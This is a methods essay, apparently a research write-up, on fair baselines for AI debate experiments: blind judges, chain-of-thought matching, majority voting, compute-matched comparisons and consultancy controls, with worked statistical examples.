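The debate judge also sees any clues in the answer options, so these clues don't necessarily make the comparison unfair. But they leave less room for debate to improve accuracy. If badly written options let the blind judge score 80 percent, debate can add at most 20 percentage points.

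### When the judges are people

Because people remember what they have read, Khan and colleagues could not show anyone the same question twice, or even two questions about the same story. This left them 200 usable questions for all their experiments with people. They ran the blind condition as a separate experiment, with 480 judgements on 24 questions, and used 47 other questions for the main test. The rise from 60 percent accuracy for blind human judges to 88 percent with debate could therefore be partly due to the different questions.

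This probably doesn't explain most of the 28 points. Across several experiments with different questions and debaters, human judges who read debates without asking questions scored between 86 and 92 percent. Blind scores may vary more than that between sets, though, and 24 questions is a small sample.

A rotation would solve the problem, with some judges answering a question blind and others answering it after a debate. Every question then appears in both conditions, but no judge sees it twice. Khan and colleagues used this kind of rotation, called a Latin square, to divide questions between debate and consultancy, and they could have included the blind condition in it.

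Judges' experience can also affect the baseline. Khan and colleagues began the blind experiment two months after they started showing debates to their judges. The judges got no feedback after their training, but convincing debates may still have taught them what correct answers to such questions look like. Some of the 60 percent could come from this practice.

Blind judges should come from the same pool as the debate judges and do the same work. Khan and colleagues reduced 30 recruits to 21, based on how often each agreed with the others and how well they explained their choices. Everyone had to explain each answer. This is worth requiring of blind judges too, since people with nothing to read may otherwise click at random. Judges also gave each answer a probability between 5 and 95 percent, and they couldn't enter 50, so they had to choose. The order of the options also matters, because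 people showed little position bias when they read debates but noticeably more when they answered blind.

### Asking before and after the debate

Another solution is to ask the same person before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. This needs fewer people, because each judge serves as their own comparison, and it shows who changed their mind. If accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent, the debate may have corrected 10 percent of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30 percent and spoiled 20, and comparing two separate groups wouldn't show which.

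When the same judge answers before and after the debate, the first answer may affect the second. A judge who has committed to an answer may read the debate looking for reasons to keep it. This anchoring makes debate look less useful than it is. Judges may also switch answers because they take the repeated question as a hint that they were wrong the first time.

With enough participants, an experimenter can measure both effects by using four groups:

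- one answers blind, once;
- one reads the debate and then answers, once;
- one answers, reads the debate and answers again;
- one answers, does something unrelated and answers again.

If the people who answered only after the debate are as accurate as those who also answered before it, anchoring had little effect on average. The group that saw no debate shows how many people change their answer just because someone asks again.

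A language model can answer blind in one session and judge the debate in a new one, with no memory of its first answer, so this design is unnecessary for model judges. If both answers come from the same conversation, the model reads its first answer along with the debate, which may bias its second answer toward the first.

### Choosing questions by their blind score

Testing debate only on questions that the blind judge got wrong can show a large gain even if the debate doesn't help the judge. Experimenters may be tempted to choose these questions because they are the ones where the judge needs help.

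Suppose a blind judge has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions. It answers each question once and gets 40 wrong. The experimenter keeps those 40, so blind accuracy on them is 0 percent by construction. But the judge was only unlucky, and still has a 60 percent chance on each. If it answers them again, still blind, it will get about 24 right. A debate that the judge ignored would therefore seem to raise accuracy from 0 to 60 percent.

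The same error occurs in reverse on the 60 questions the judge got right. On a second attempt it will get about 24 of them wrong, and the debate will seem to have lowered accuracy on them from 100 to 60 percent. Over all 100 questions, the 24 apparent corrections and the 24 apparent losses cancel out. This is why claims that debate "fixed" a certain share of a judge's errors need particular care.

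Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the illusion but does not remove it. Let the judge have a 90 percent chance on half of the questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half, so that the average is still 60. It will miss about 5 of the easier questions and 35 of the harder ones. On a second attempt it will get 4.5 and 10.5 of these right on average, which is 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent. In general, if *p* is the judge's chance on a question, its expected accuracy on the questions it missed once is

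E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p],

with both averages taken over the original set. This is zero only if the judge has no chance at all on any question it can miss.

Making the judge's answers repeatable doesn't make 0 percent a reliable baseline. Khan and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a blind judge would repeat its mistakes. But the debate condition uses a different prompt, and almost any added text can change the answer of a judge that was close to undecided.

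The simplest remedy is to keep all the questions. An experimenter who wants only hard ones can select them by another measure, as Khan and colleagues did with their hurried annotators, before running the blind judge. The experimenter can also select them with the blind judge itself, as long as the baseline comes from new samples. At temperature 0, this means using a differently worded blind prompt for the selection, because running the same prompt twice would mostly return the same answers.

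## Letting the blind judge reason before it answers

A judge can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. This can raise or lower the judge's accuracy, with or without a debate. If only one of the blind judge and the judge that reads the debate reasons this way, the effect on its accuracy can look like an effect of the debate.

### What reasoning can and cannot add

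A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. A judge that has to answer immediately can therefore do little computation on a hard problem, while a judge that writes out intermediate steps can do more and build on its earlier results. For example, if the options for 17 × 24 are 408 and 418, a judge that has written "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" only has to add two numbers. Similarly, in a logic puzzle where Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores and no carnivore is herbivorous, the judge can apply one rule at a time.

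Reasoning can't supply a fact that appears only in a passage the judge hasn't read. Khan and colleagues told their blind model judges to think step by step about stories they had never seen, and the judges still scored 48 percent. A blind judge can at most look for clues in the wording, and tempting wrong options can make those clues misleading. A debate judge has quotations to compare, so reasoning may help it on questions where it doesn't help the blind judge.

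Reasoning can also talk a judge out of a correct first guess. Let *b* be the judge's accuracy without reasoning, *r* the share of its wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that reasoning spoils. Its accuracy with reasoning is then

b(1 − s) + (1 − b)r.

Suppose reasoning corrects 40 percent of the wrong answers (r) and spoils 10 percent of the right ones (s). A judge who starts at 70 percent accuracy rises to 75, but one who starts at 90 falls to 85, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. Reasoning helps only if r/s is greater than b/(1 − b), where b is the judge's starting accuracy. That threshold is about 2.3 for the first judge and 9 for the second. The risk of spoiling right answers is probably greatest on questions that depend on recall or a general impression, because they offer no steps to work through and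 the judge may write a plausible case for the wrong option and then choose it.

### What happened when judges reasoned

The broadest test on debate judges comes from Kenton and colleagues (2024), who compared judges that gave only an answer with judges that explained their reasoning first. They used four judge models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5) and nine tasks. Three tasks had an article hidden from the judge, five had no hidden material, and one used college-level questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. Reasoning first did not consistently help any judge, whether they grouped the results by task type or looked at each task separately, and it sometimes lowered accuracy.

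The experiment could have missed modest effects on single tasks, because each task had only 128 questions. At 70 percent accuracy, the margin of error on one score is about 8 percentage points. Two independent scores could differ by 11 points through chance, or by about 5 points when the five tasks without hidden material are combined, although asking the same questions in both conditions narrows these ranges. The results therefore count against a large general benefit, but the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points on, for example, mathematics.

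Kenton and colleagues were surprised by the losses. They suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself may disregard the debaters' reasoning, which might be better than its own. If so, letting the judge reason would lower accuracy in debate and consultancy but not in the blind condition, where the judge has no one else's reasoning to disregard. The measured gain from debate would then shrink even if the debates were just as good.

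The form of the questions may also have made reasoning less useful. In the mathematics task, the judge chose between two computer programs, and in the logic task, PrOntoQA, it chose between two chains of reasoning. In both tasks the steps were already written out, so the judge had to find a mistake in them instead of working out an answer. A model that gains a lot from reasoning when it solves such problems itself might gain much less here.

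Reasoning also has to be good enough to fix the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. In 11 of the twelve debates about PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Of the twelve mistakes on TruthfulQA, only one was a logical error by the judge, and six involved ambiguous questions. More careful reasoning could have prevented many of the logical errors, but would do little about ambiguous questions.

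Training a judge to reason like a person doesn't necessarily help either. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. It became more accurate when they trained it to give only the letter of the correct answer, but less accurate when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. They suspect that imitating people kept the model from learning to deliberate effectively.

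Larger models seem to benefit more from reasoning before they answer. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the average of 15 human ratings per speech. When the models had to justify their scores, most of the larger ones agreed slightly better with people, while some of the smaller ones agreed less, perhaps partly because the scoring program could not find a rating in some replies. This is limited evidence about debate experiments, because a judge can agree with people about which speech is good and still pick the wrong answer to a factual question.

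These results don't show how reasoning would affect a judge in 2026. The models Kenton and colleagues tested are more than two years old, and companies have since trained models specifically to reason. An experimenter has to measure the effect again for each new judge and task.

### Mismatched prompts

Because Khan and colleagues let the blind and debate judges reason but not the source-text judge, the mismatch affects their upper reference point and any figure that depends on it. They report the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between the blind judge and the source-text judge that debate closes. With accuracies of 48 percent for the blind judge, 75.6 for the debate judge and 92.5 for the source-text judge, this is

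(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 62 percent.

If reasoning would have raised the source-text judge's accuracy to 96 percent, the share would be 57.5 percent. The source-text judge was already so accurate that the mismatch makes little difference here. The mismatch could matter much more on a task where the judge has to calculate something from the passage.

Their figures on confidence have a similar problem. They measured accuracy with reasoning, but they measured confidence from the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the letters A and B when it had to reply with a single letter. Their finding that model judges are overconfident therefore applies to judges that did not reason. This mismatch is hard to avoid when confidence is measured from letter probabilities, because a judge that has just written "so the answer must be A" will give A a probability close to 100 percent. To measure a reasoning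 judge's confidence, an experimenter can have it state a probability in its answer.

The blind judge and the debate judge can reason differently even when both are prompted to reason. With the prompts Kenton and colleagues used to test reasoning, the blind judge considers the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, while the debate judge considers those of the debaters' arguments. The blind judge may therefore solve a mathematics problem while the debate judge only grades the arguments. One remedy is to tell both judges to work out their own answer first, then have the debate judge weigh its answer against the debaters' arguments.

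### The four-cell design

The most reliable way to separate the effects of reasoning and debate is to run all four combinations on the same questions. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 55% | 68% | 13 points |
| Debate judge | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| Gain from debate | 11 points | 2 points | |

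Comparing a debate judge that reasons with a blind judge that answers at once would show a 15-point gain from debate. The gain is 11 points when neither judge reasons and 2 points when both do. Comparing a debate judge that doesn't reason with a blind judge that does would make debate appear to cause a 2-point loss.

In this example, the judge could have gained most of what it gains from the debate by reasoning on its own. Of the four judges, only the blind judge without reasoning gets no help from anyone's reasoning. In the experiments by Khan and Kenton, the debaters thought privately before writing each argument, so even a debate judge that answered at once could read the results of their thinking. Some of the 11 points may therefore come simply from having someone reason about the problem.

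With a hidden passage, the pattern could be different. Suppose the blind judge scores 50 percent with or without reasoning, while the debate judge scores 70 percent without it and 76 percent with it. The gain from debate is then 20 points without reasoning and 26 with it. The unmatched comparison also gives 26, because reasoning doesn't change the blind judge's score. The experimenter has to run both blind conditions to know this, but they take little compute because the prompts are short.

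When the judge is weaker than the debaters but sees the same material, Khan and colleagues recommend comparing debate with the judge's performance when it reasons step by step or sees a few worked examples. By that standard, the 2-point gain is the main result in the four-cell example. The 11-point gain is still worth reporting, because the difference between the two shows how far the judge's own reasoning can replace the debate.

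In their own tests with GPT-4 as both judge and debaters, Khan and colleagues used an even stricter baseline, the best result from four ways of prompting a single model. This is sensible, but the highest of several scores tends to overstate accuracy because it is partly due to luck. If four prompts are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest will on average be about 4 points above the true accuracy. The bias is smaller when all four prompts are tested on the same questions, because their errors are correlated. It disappears if the experimenter chooses the prompt using one set of questions and measures its accuracy on another.

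### Models that always reason

Many models released in 2025 and 2026 are reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before replying. Users often see only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it. Sternlicht and colleagues included four reasoning models among their judges: o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models were not always better judges, as o3 agreed with people less than some simpler models did.

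Telling a reasoning model to state only its answer shortens the visible reply but doesn't stop the model from reasoning first. An experimenter who reused an older answer-only prompt could mistake a reasoning judge for one that answers immediately. Some models have a setting that turns reasoning off. Others offer only levels of effort, and the lowest level may still involve some reasoning. For those models, the columns of the four-cell table should read "low effort" and "high effort".

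Using the same reasoning setting in both conditions doesn't ensure the same amount of reasoning. A judge that reads a debate may stop early because a debater has already done the calculation, or reason for longer because it has two arguments to check. These differences are part of the debate's effect if the judge has no limit on its reasoning, but a token limit can make the comparison unfair. If the blind judge reaches the limit more often and the experimenter counts unfinished replies as wrong, the baseline drops, as it does when a blind judge refuses to answer.

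For each condition, an experimenter should report:

- the exact model version, the effort setting and any token limit;
- the average number of reasoning tokens, and how much it varied between questions;
- how many replies reached the limit without an answer, and how the experimenter scored them;
- whether the prompt also called for visible reasoning.

Providers generally charge for hidden reasoning tokens, so an experimenter can usually report how many were used even if the text is unavailable. If the two conditions differ greatly, it helps to run both at several effort levels and compare their accuracy at similar amounts of reasoning. It also helps to compare the length of the blind judge's reasoning with the length of the debate. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, and a blind judge that could write only 100 words would have far less to work with.

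### A judge without reasoning as a weak overseer

Experimenters sometimes turn off the judge's reasoning, including in experiments that train the debaters, because this is an easy way to make the judge weaker than the debaters. Unlike switching to a smaller model, it leaves the judge's knowledge and reading ability mostly intact.

Not letting the blind judge reason is legitimate if the debate judge can't reason either and the experimenter wants to know whether debate would help an overseer who can't solve the problem alone. It also makes sense if the judge in the real system won't reason, for example because it has to judge millions of answers and reasoning would cost too much. In that case, the comparison also has to include the cost of producing and reading the debates, and a blind judge might make better use of the same budget by reasoning.

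A judge that can't reason before it answers is a poor stand-in for a person who reads a debate carefully. People can think about a problem before and after they hear the arguments, and a weak overseer would presumably use whatever ability it had. Removing reasoning may also make the judge bad at calculation while leaving it good at recognizing someone else's correct calculation. Debate would look especially useful with such a judge, but a real overseer who struggled with the problem might struggle with the debate too.

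An experimenter can check this with a smaller model that reasons but has about the same blind accuracy as the weakened judge. In the invented example, the weakened judge scores 55 percent blind and gains 11 points from debate. If the smaller model gains about as much, the weakened judge is a reasonable substitute. If it gains only a point or two, most of the 11 points come from the way the experimenter weakened the judge.

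## Taking a majority vote of blind judges

An experimenter can also ask a blind judge the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer. When each vote comes with its own chain of thought, researchers call the method self-consistency. Voting needs no debaters and often raises accuracy, so a debate is hard to justify if it isn't more accurate than the vote.

### How to run the vote

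Each vote should come from a new session, so that the judge can't see its earlier answers. The temperature has to be above 0, or the extra votes will nearly always repeat the first, but a higher temperature can make each vote worse. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave school mathematics problems to a small model, Ministral 3 8B. It solved 90.7 percent with a single answer at temperature 0, but only 74.7 percent with three votes at temperature 0.7. They suspect the higher temperature lowered the accuracy, though each vote also had only a third of the single answer's token limit. It is therefore worth reporting the accuracy of one answer at temperature 0 next to the accuracy of the vote.

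An odd number of valid votes between two options can't produce a tie. If the number is even, the experimenter can break ties at random, but the last vote then doesn't improve accuracy. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that six votes are exactly as accurate as five. Counting a tie as a wrong answer would unfairly lower the baseline.

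Collecting more votes than the comparison needs is efficient. With 15 votes per question, an experimenter can calculate the average accuracy across all possible groups of three, five or seven. This gives a steadier estimate than a single group of five and shows whether accuracy is still rising as groups get larger.

### The formula for independent votes

Suppose that each vote on a question is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For an odd number of votes *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

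Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *k* is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* votes are correct. With five votes and p = 0.6, the chance of exactly three correct votes is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6 percent. The chance of four is 25.9 percent and the chance of five is 7.8 percent, so the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time.

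Adding more votes makes the majority more likely to be right if *p* is above one half, and more likely to be wrong if *p* is below one half.

### Two test sets with the same accuracy

Repeated votes by one model on one question are independent given p, the probability that a single vote on that question is right. But p varies from question to question, so votes on the same question are not independent when the whole test set is pooled. For example, a single vote is right 60 percent of the time on a set where every question has p = 0.6, and also on a set where 60 percent of the questions have p = 0.8 and the other 40 percent have p = 0.3.

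| Votes | First set | Second set | Second set, easier questions | Second set, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 62.4% | 89.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 62.8% | 98.0% | 9.9% |
| 21 | 82.6% | 61.0% | 99.9% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |

On the second set, voting raises accuracy by at most about 3 points, and adding more votes then erases the whole gain. At first, accuracy rises faster on the easier questions than it falls on the harder ones. Later, it can barely rise any further on the easier questions but is still falling on the harder ones. With unlimited votes, accuracy is the share of questions on which a single vote is more likely right than wrong.

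Real models show the same pattern. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that a mixture of easy and hard questions can make accuracy rise and then fall as calls are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 did this on multiple-choice physics questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding work met each item on a checklist. On about a fifth of the items, it was wrong in most of its nine runs. Its accuracy on these items fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 2.4 percent with seven and 0 with nine. The zero was inevitable because the items were selected using the same nine runs, but the decline before it follows the formula.

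An experimenter can learn a lot about a test set by asking the blind judge each question twice. On the first set above, the second vote is right 60 percent of the time whatever the first one was. On the second set, it is right 70 percent of the time after a correct vote and 45 percent after a wrong one, because a correct vote suggests that the question is easy. Liu proves that a majority of three votes is more accurate than a single vote if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The first set meets this condition, since 48 percent of its pairs have exactly one correct answer and 16 percent have none. The second set, with 36 percent and 22 percent, does not. Three votes can still help when the condition isn't met, as they do slightly on the second set. The percentages are uncertain when the set of questions is small.

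These results suggest that voting will not help a blind judge much in the story experiments. The judge is mostly guessing, and the tempting wrong options probably push *p* below one half on many questions. Voting helps more when the judge can see the whole problem and is often, but not reliably, right.

### Different orders, models and people

Votes from one model share its biases, so adding votes can make the majority verdict more biased. Position bias is one example. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three models to compare pairs of answers in both orders, and the verdicts were inconsistent for 25 to 76 percent of the pairs.

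Suppose a judge is right 80 percent of the time when the correct option comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. If the order stays fixed across five votes, the majority is right 94.2 percent of the time when the correct option is first and 31.7 percent when it is second, an average of 63 percent. If the experimenter picks the order at random for every vote, each vote is right 60 percent of the time and the majority of five is right 68.3 percent of the time. The debate judge's votes should be collected in the same way.

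Using different models helps for a similar reason. Suppose five models each find 60 percent of the questions easy (p = 0.8) and 40 percent hard (p = 0.3), like the judge on the second test set. If each model's hard questions were an independent random selection, a majority vote with one vote from each model would be right 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for five votes from one model. Real models learn from similar data and make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

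A weak voter can also cancel the benefit. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), the pooled votes of several small models sometimes beat the best of those models by more than 10 points on knowledge questions. But accuracy depended mainly on how good the individual models were, and adding more model families gave no further advantage. Spreading one model's votes over several temperatures didn't help either, changing average accuracy by less than half a point.

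People differ, so pooling their answers can remove individual slips and blind spots. Khan and colleagues collected four to eight human verdicts per question in each protocol and tried several ways of combining them. Adding up the judges' stated confidence in each answer worked best, raising accuracy with debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Debate still had higher accuracy than consultancy after pooling. Their blind experiment had about 20 answers per question, enough to calculate a pooled blind score.

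A mixed panel is a fair baseline only if the same panel also judges the debates. Otherwise, the blind panel's accuracy could be higher just because one of its members is better than the debate judge. Adding the debater models to the blind panel would be a larger change, because debate is supposed to help when nobody can simply trust the stronger model's answer. Their votes are still informative, but they measure the stronger model's knowledge, and the supervisor may have no way to get honest votes from that model.

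### The debate judge has to vote too

A judge that reads a debate also makes random mistakes, and taking a majority vote can remove some of them. Using a majority vote for the blind judge but not the debate judge therefore makes the comparison unfair to debate. Doing the reverse would wrongly attribute any improvement from voting to debate.

The second test set shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the debates leave the easier questions at p = 0.8 but raise the harder ones from 0.3 to 0.55, or in a less successful version to 0.48:

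| Judge | One vote | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60% |
| Debate, harder questions at 0.55 | 70.0% | 80.2% | 100% |
| Debate, harder questions at 0.48 | 67.2% | 75.0% | 60% |

For the better debates, the gain over blind judging is 10 points when both conditions use one vote and about 17 when both use a majority of five. Comparing one debate verdict with the majority of five blind votes would give a gain of 7 points, and comparing the majority of five debate verdicts with one blind vote would give 20.

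The table also shows that a good argument can change which answer the judge prefers, while extra votes only make the majority more likely to choose the answer the judge already prefers. The debates in the second row change the judge's preference on the harder questions, which is why their advantage keeps growing. Those in the last row bring the judge close to changing its preference but don't change it, so their advantage eventually disappears. Testing both judges with several numbers of votes can distinguish these cases when a single-vote comparison can't.

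Khan and colleagues tested majority voting on 400 story questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debate judge. Taking three votes at temperature 0.8, each with its own reasoning, raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19 percent of the errors. More votes brought no further gain. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point, presumably because the judge consistently believed some of the dishonest consultants.

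Majority voting gained 4 points, less than independent votes would have. If that gain removed 19 percent of all errors, a single verdict was wrong about 21 percent of the time. With independent votes and equally hard questions, three votes would have raised accuracy from 79 to about 89 percent, and five to about 93 percent. Most of the judge's remaining errors were therefore probably ones it made consistently, which only better debates or a better judge could fix. The 4-point gain may also be slightly overstated, because several temperatures were tried.

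An experimenter can collect the debate judge's votes from one transcript or from several new debates. Several verdicts on one transcript average out the judge's random mistakes, but they all depend on the same arguments. One verdict on each of several new debates also averages out the debaters' luck, such as when the honest debater misses the best quotation, but this takes much more work. The report should state which method the experimenter used, because "five votes" could mean five verdicts on one debate or one verdict on each of five debates.

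### Matching by computation

Giving both judges the same number of votes tests whether the transcript helps, but not whether the debate was worth the compute it used. A test of that should let the blind judge use as much compute as the whole debate.

The simplest measure is the number of model calls. Two debaters over three rounds make six calls and the verdict makes a seventh, so the blind judge gets seven votes. But a debater is often a larger model than the judge, and it has to reread the growing transcript every round. A worked example shows how much this matters. The figures are invented:

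- The question takes 300 tokens, and the judge writes 400 tokens each time it answers, with or without a debate.
- In each turn, a debater writes 300 tokens of private reasoning and a 200-token argument.
- Every token a model writes costs five times as much as a token it reads, and the debater model costs ten times as much as the judge model.

| Measure | Whole debate | One blind vote | Blind votes for the same amount |
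|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Tokens read and written | 9,100 | 700 | 13 |
| Price, in units of one token read by the judge | 195,500 | 2,300 | 85 |

The blind judge could have 7, 13 or 85 votes, depending on the measure. The gap is wider in story experiments, where both debaters need the passage in every round. A story of 7,000 tokens adds 42,000 tokens per debate, although providers may charge less for text that a model has recently processed. In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues also generated 16 versions of every argument and kept the most persuasive, which took 96 debater calls per debate, not counting the calls to rate the arguments.

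The blind judge doesn't have to use the whole allowance. On the second test set, 85 votes would be worse than five. A fairer comparison treats the cost of the debate as an upper limit and uses separate questions to choose the best number of votes within it. The blind judge might also do better with fewer votes and longer reasoning.

A human judge's time may cost more than all the model calls combined. If so, the relevant comparison is between one person reading a debate and several people answering blind for the same number of paid hours.

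Methods with the same token limit may still use different numbers of tokens. Hu and colleagues allowed every method to write at most 960 tokens per question. One method took three votes. The other made seven calls, with two copies of a model exchanging arguments over three rounds before a moderator gave a verdict. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the vote used a median of 26 to 117 tokens in total, depending on the model, while the exchange used a median of 422 to 518. Any advantage for the exchange could therefore come from the additional writing.

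The results were mixed anyway. On MuSiQue, the exchange beat voting by 3.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B and lost by 2 points with Ministral. On school mathematics, it lost by more than 22 points with Llama and won by 4.6 with Ministral, whose voting score was unusually low, as described earlier.

These averages combine many changes in both directions. For Llama on MuSiQue, the exchange corrected a wrong majority answer on 47 of 300 questions and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 37. On 17 of the 47, all three votes were for the same wrong answer, so more votes would probably not have helped. The abstract reports that 66 percent of the corrected cases were unanimous, but the paper's counts give 36 percent. The higher figure matches the counts only if it includes votes that split two to one.

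### Group discussion is a different experiment

Many papers use "multi-agent debate" to mean something closer to a group discussion. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds. The final answer is decided by majority vote. No model has to defend an assigned answer, there is usually no separate judge, and the models are typically equals with the same information. These experiments test whether a group of models can improve its own answers, not whether a judge can supervise stronger debaters.

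Group discussion often beats a single model, but the gain could come from having more votes rather than from the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this by comparing a discussion among five copies of a model with a plain vote on their first answers. It used seven sets of questions and three forms of discussion, each with two, three or five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single model averaged 72.1 percent, the best form of discussion 73.8 and the plain vote 76.9. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. The vote needed only five model calls, while even two rounds of discussion needed fifteen.

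Much of Qwen's result comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and the discussion with the best overall average scored 76. Without arithmetic, the two are nearly tied, at 73.2 percent for voting and 73.4 for discussion, while Llama's vote still leads by about 2 points. These results suggest that discussion added little or nothing to voting and occasionally lowered scores substantially.

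Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that represents each agent's belief as an urn of balls, each standing for an answer. An agent with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. Whenever it hears another agent's answer, it adds a ball for that answer. If the others are also right 60 percent of the time, hearing five answers adds, on average, three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so the share stays at 60 percent. A particular discussion can move the agent either way, but the expected belief never changes, which makes the process a martingale.

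In this model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. Debate is meant to work because sound arguments do have more influence. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with an opposing theorem, under which discussion beats the initial vote if certain conditions hold. Which theorem applies depends on whether correct arguments persuade models more than incorrect ones, which only experiments can settle. Discussion beat voting by a wide margin when Choi and colleagues artificially made agents keep any correct answer they reached, but real agents aren't told which answers to keep.

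The broadest test so far, by Ferreira and colleagues, used 23 open models and gave discussion and voting the same number of answers. Three agents discussing for three rounds produce nine answers, so the control was a vote over nine independent answers. On four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, a single model averaged 80.4 percent, discussion 84.4 and voting 84.8. Voting was clearly better only on common-sense questions, by 2.3 points. Discussion took 1.6 times as long as voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the models had to read each other's answers. In teams of different models, discussion was about 1 point less accurate than a vote of the same models.

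Discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled (7.6 percent versus 4.0 percent). Most of the benefit came from the first exchange, but nine independent attempts helped at least as much as discussion.

Another control is to let each model revise its own answer without seeing the others'. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that discussion among identical small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision and was no more accurate. Models often adopted the majority's answer uncritically, and the final vote sometimes discarded a correct answer that one of them had already given.

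These findings apply most directly to debates in which the judge and the debaters are the same model with the same information. Such a debate is one way for the model to use computation on a problem, and voting is the obvious alternative. The findings apply much less to a judge who can't read the source text, because the judge can't learn what a story says by casting more blind votes. A weaker judge who sees the whole problem is an intermediate case, because the debaters may know things the judge doesn't, but the judge may also be able to reach the same answers by trying several times.

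In any kind of debate, a long transcript can fill a model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, and leave no room for an answer. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, this happened to five models that reason at length, and the scoring program counted their empty replies as wrong. In one comparison, discussion first appeared 1.84 points worse than voting. After they reran the affected cases with a larger window, the difference was 0.06 points. A blind judge is much less likely to have this problem because its prompt is short, so an experimenter should count the empty replies before concluding that a debate failed to help.

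## What a gain must be compared with, and how to test it

When a judge does better with a debate than without one, the arguing may not be the reason. The judge might have done as well after hearing one expert, or two experts who never replied to each other. An experimenter has to test these alternatives separately and check that the difference is larger than chance would often produce.

### What each comparison rules out

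| The debate judge beats | Explanation this rules out | What the experimenter can claim |
|---|---|---|
| A plain blind judge | The judge would have done as well from the question alone | The transcript helps this judge |
| The best blind judge, with reasoning and several votes | The judge only needed more time or more attempts | The transcript helps more than the judge's own extra effort |
| Consultancy | Any expert's argument would have helped as much | Hearing two opposed experts is better than hearing one |
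| Two separate consultants | The judge only needed a case for each answer | The debaters' replies to each other help |
| One critique without rebuttal | The first objection did all the work | The later rounds add something |
| The debaters' own answer | Trusting the stronger model would have worked as well | The judge catches some of the stronger model's errors |

Debate can beat consultancy and still do worse than the blind judge. Suppose a blind judge scores 62 percent, a misleading consultant brings that down to 55, and a debate brings it down to 59. Debate then beats consultancy by 4 points, but the judge would have done better with no help. An experimenter who reports only the consultancy comparison can't rule this out.

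The comparison with two consultants comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which used two versions of it. In one, ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenter averages the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives a truthful consultant's answer a probability of 80 percent and a lying consultant's answer 60 percent. In ordinary consultancy, the judge believes whichever consultant it hears, so it is right half the time. With averaging, the right answer gets 80 percent from one session and 40 percent from the other, for a mean of 60 percent, so the judge is right.

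In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict. The consultants can't see each other's arguments, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy should come from refutation. On story questions, Arnesen and colleagues measured 68 percent accuracy with ordinary consultancy, 72 with ensembled consultancy, 75 with double consultancy and 77 with debate. Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. The 2-point gap between double consultancy and debate may not come from refutation either, because the researchers trained the debaters and the consultants separately.

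Elasky and colleagues use "double consultancy" differently, to mean a setup in which two consultants each produce and defend their own answer, and both may defend the same one. Comparing debate with this setup tests whether debate does better only because it uses more computation, but the judge may hear only one side.

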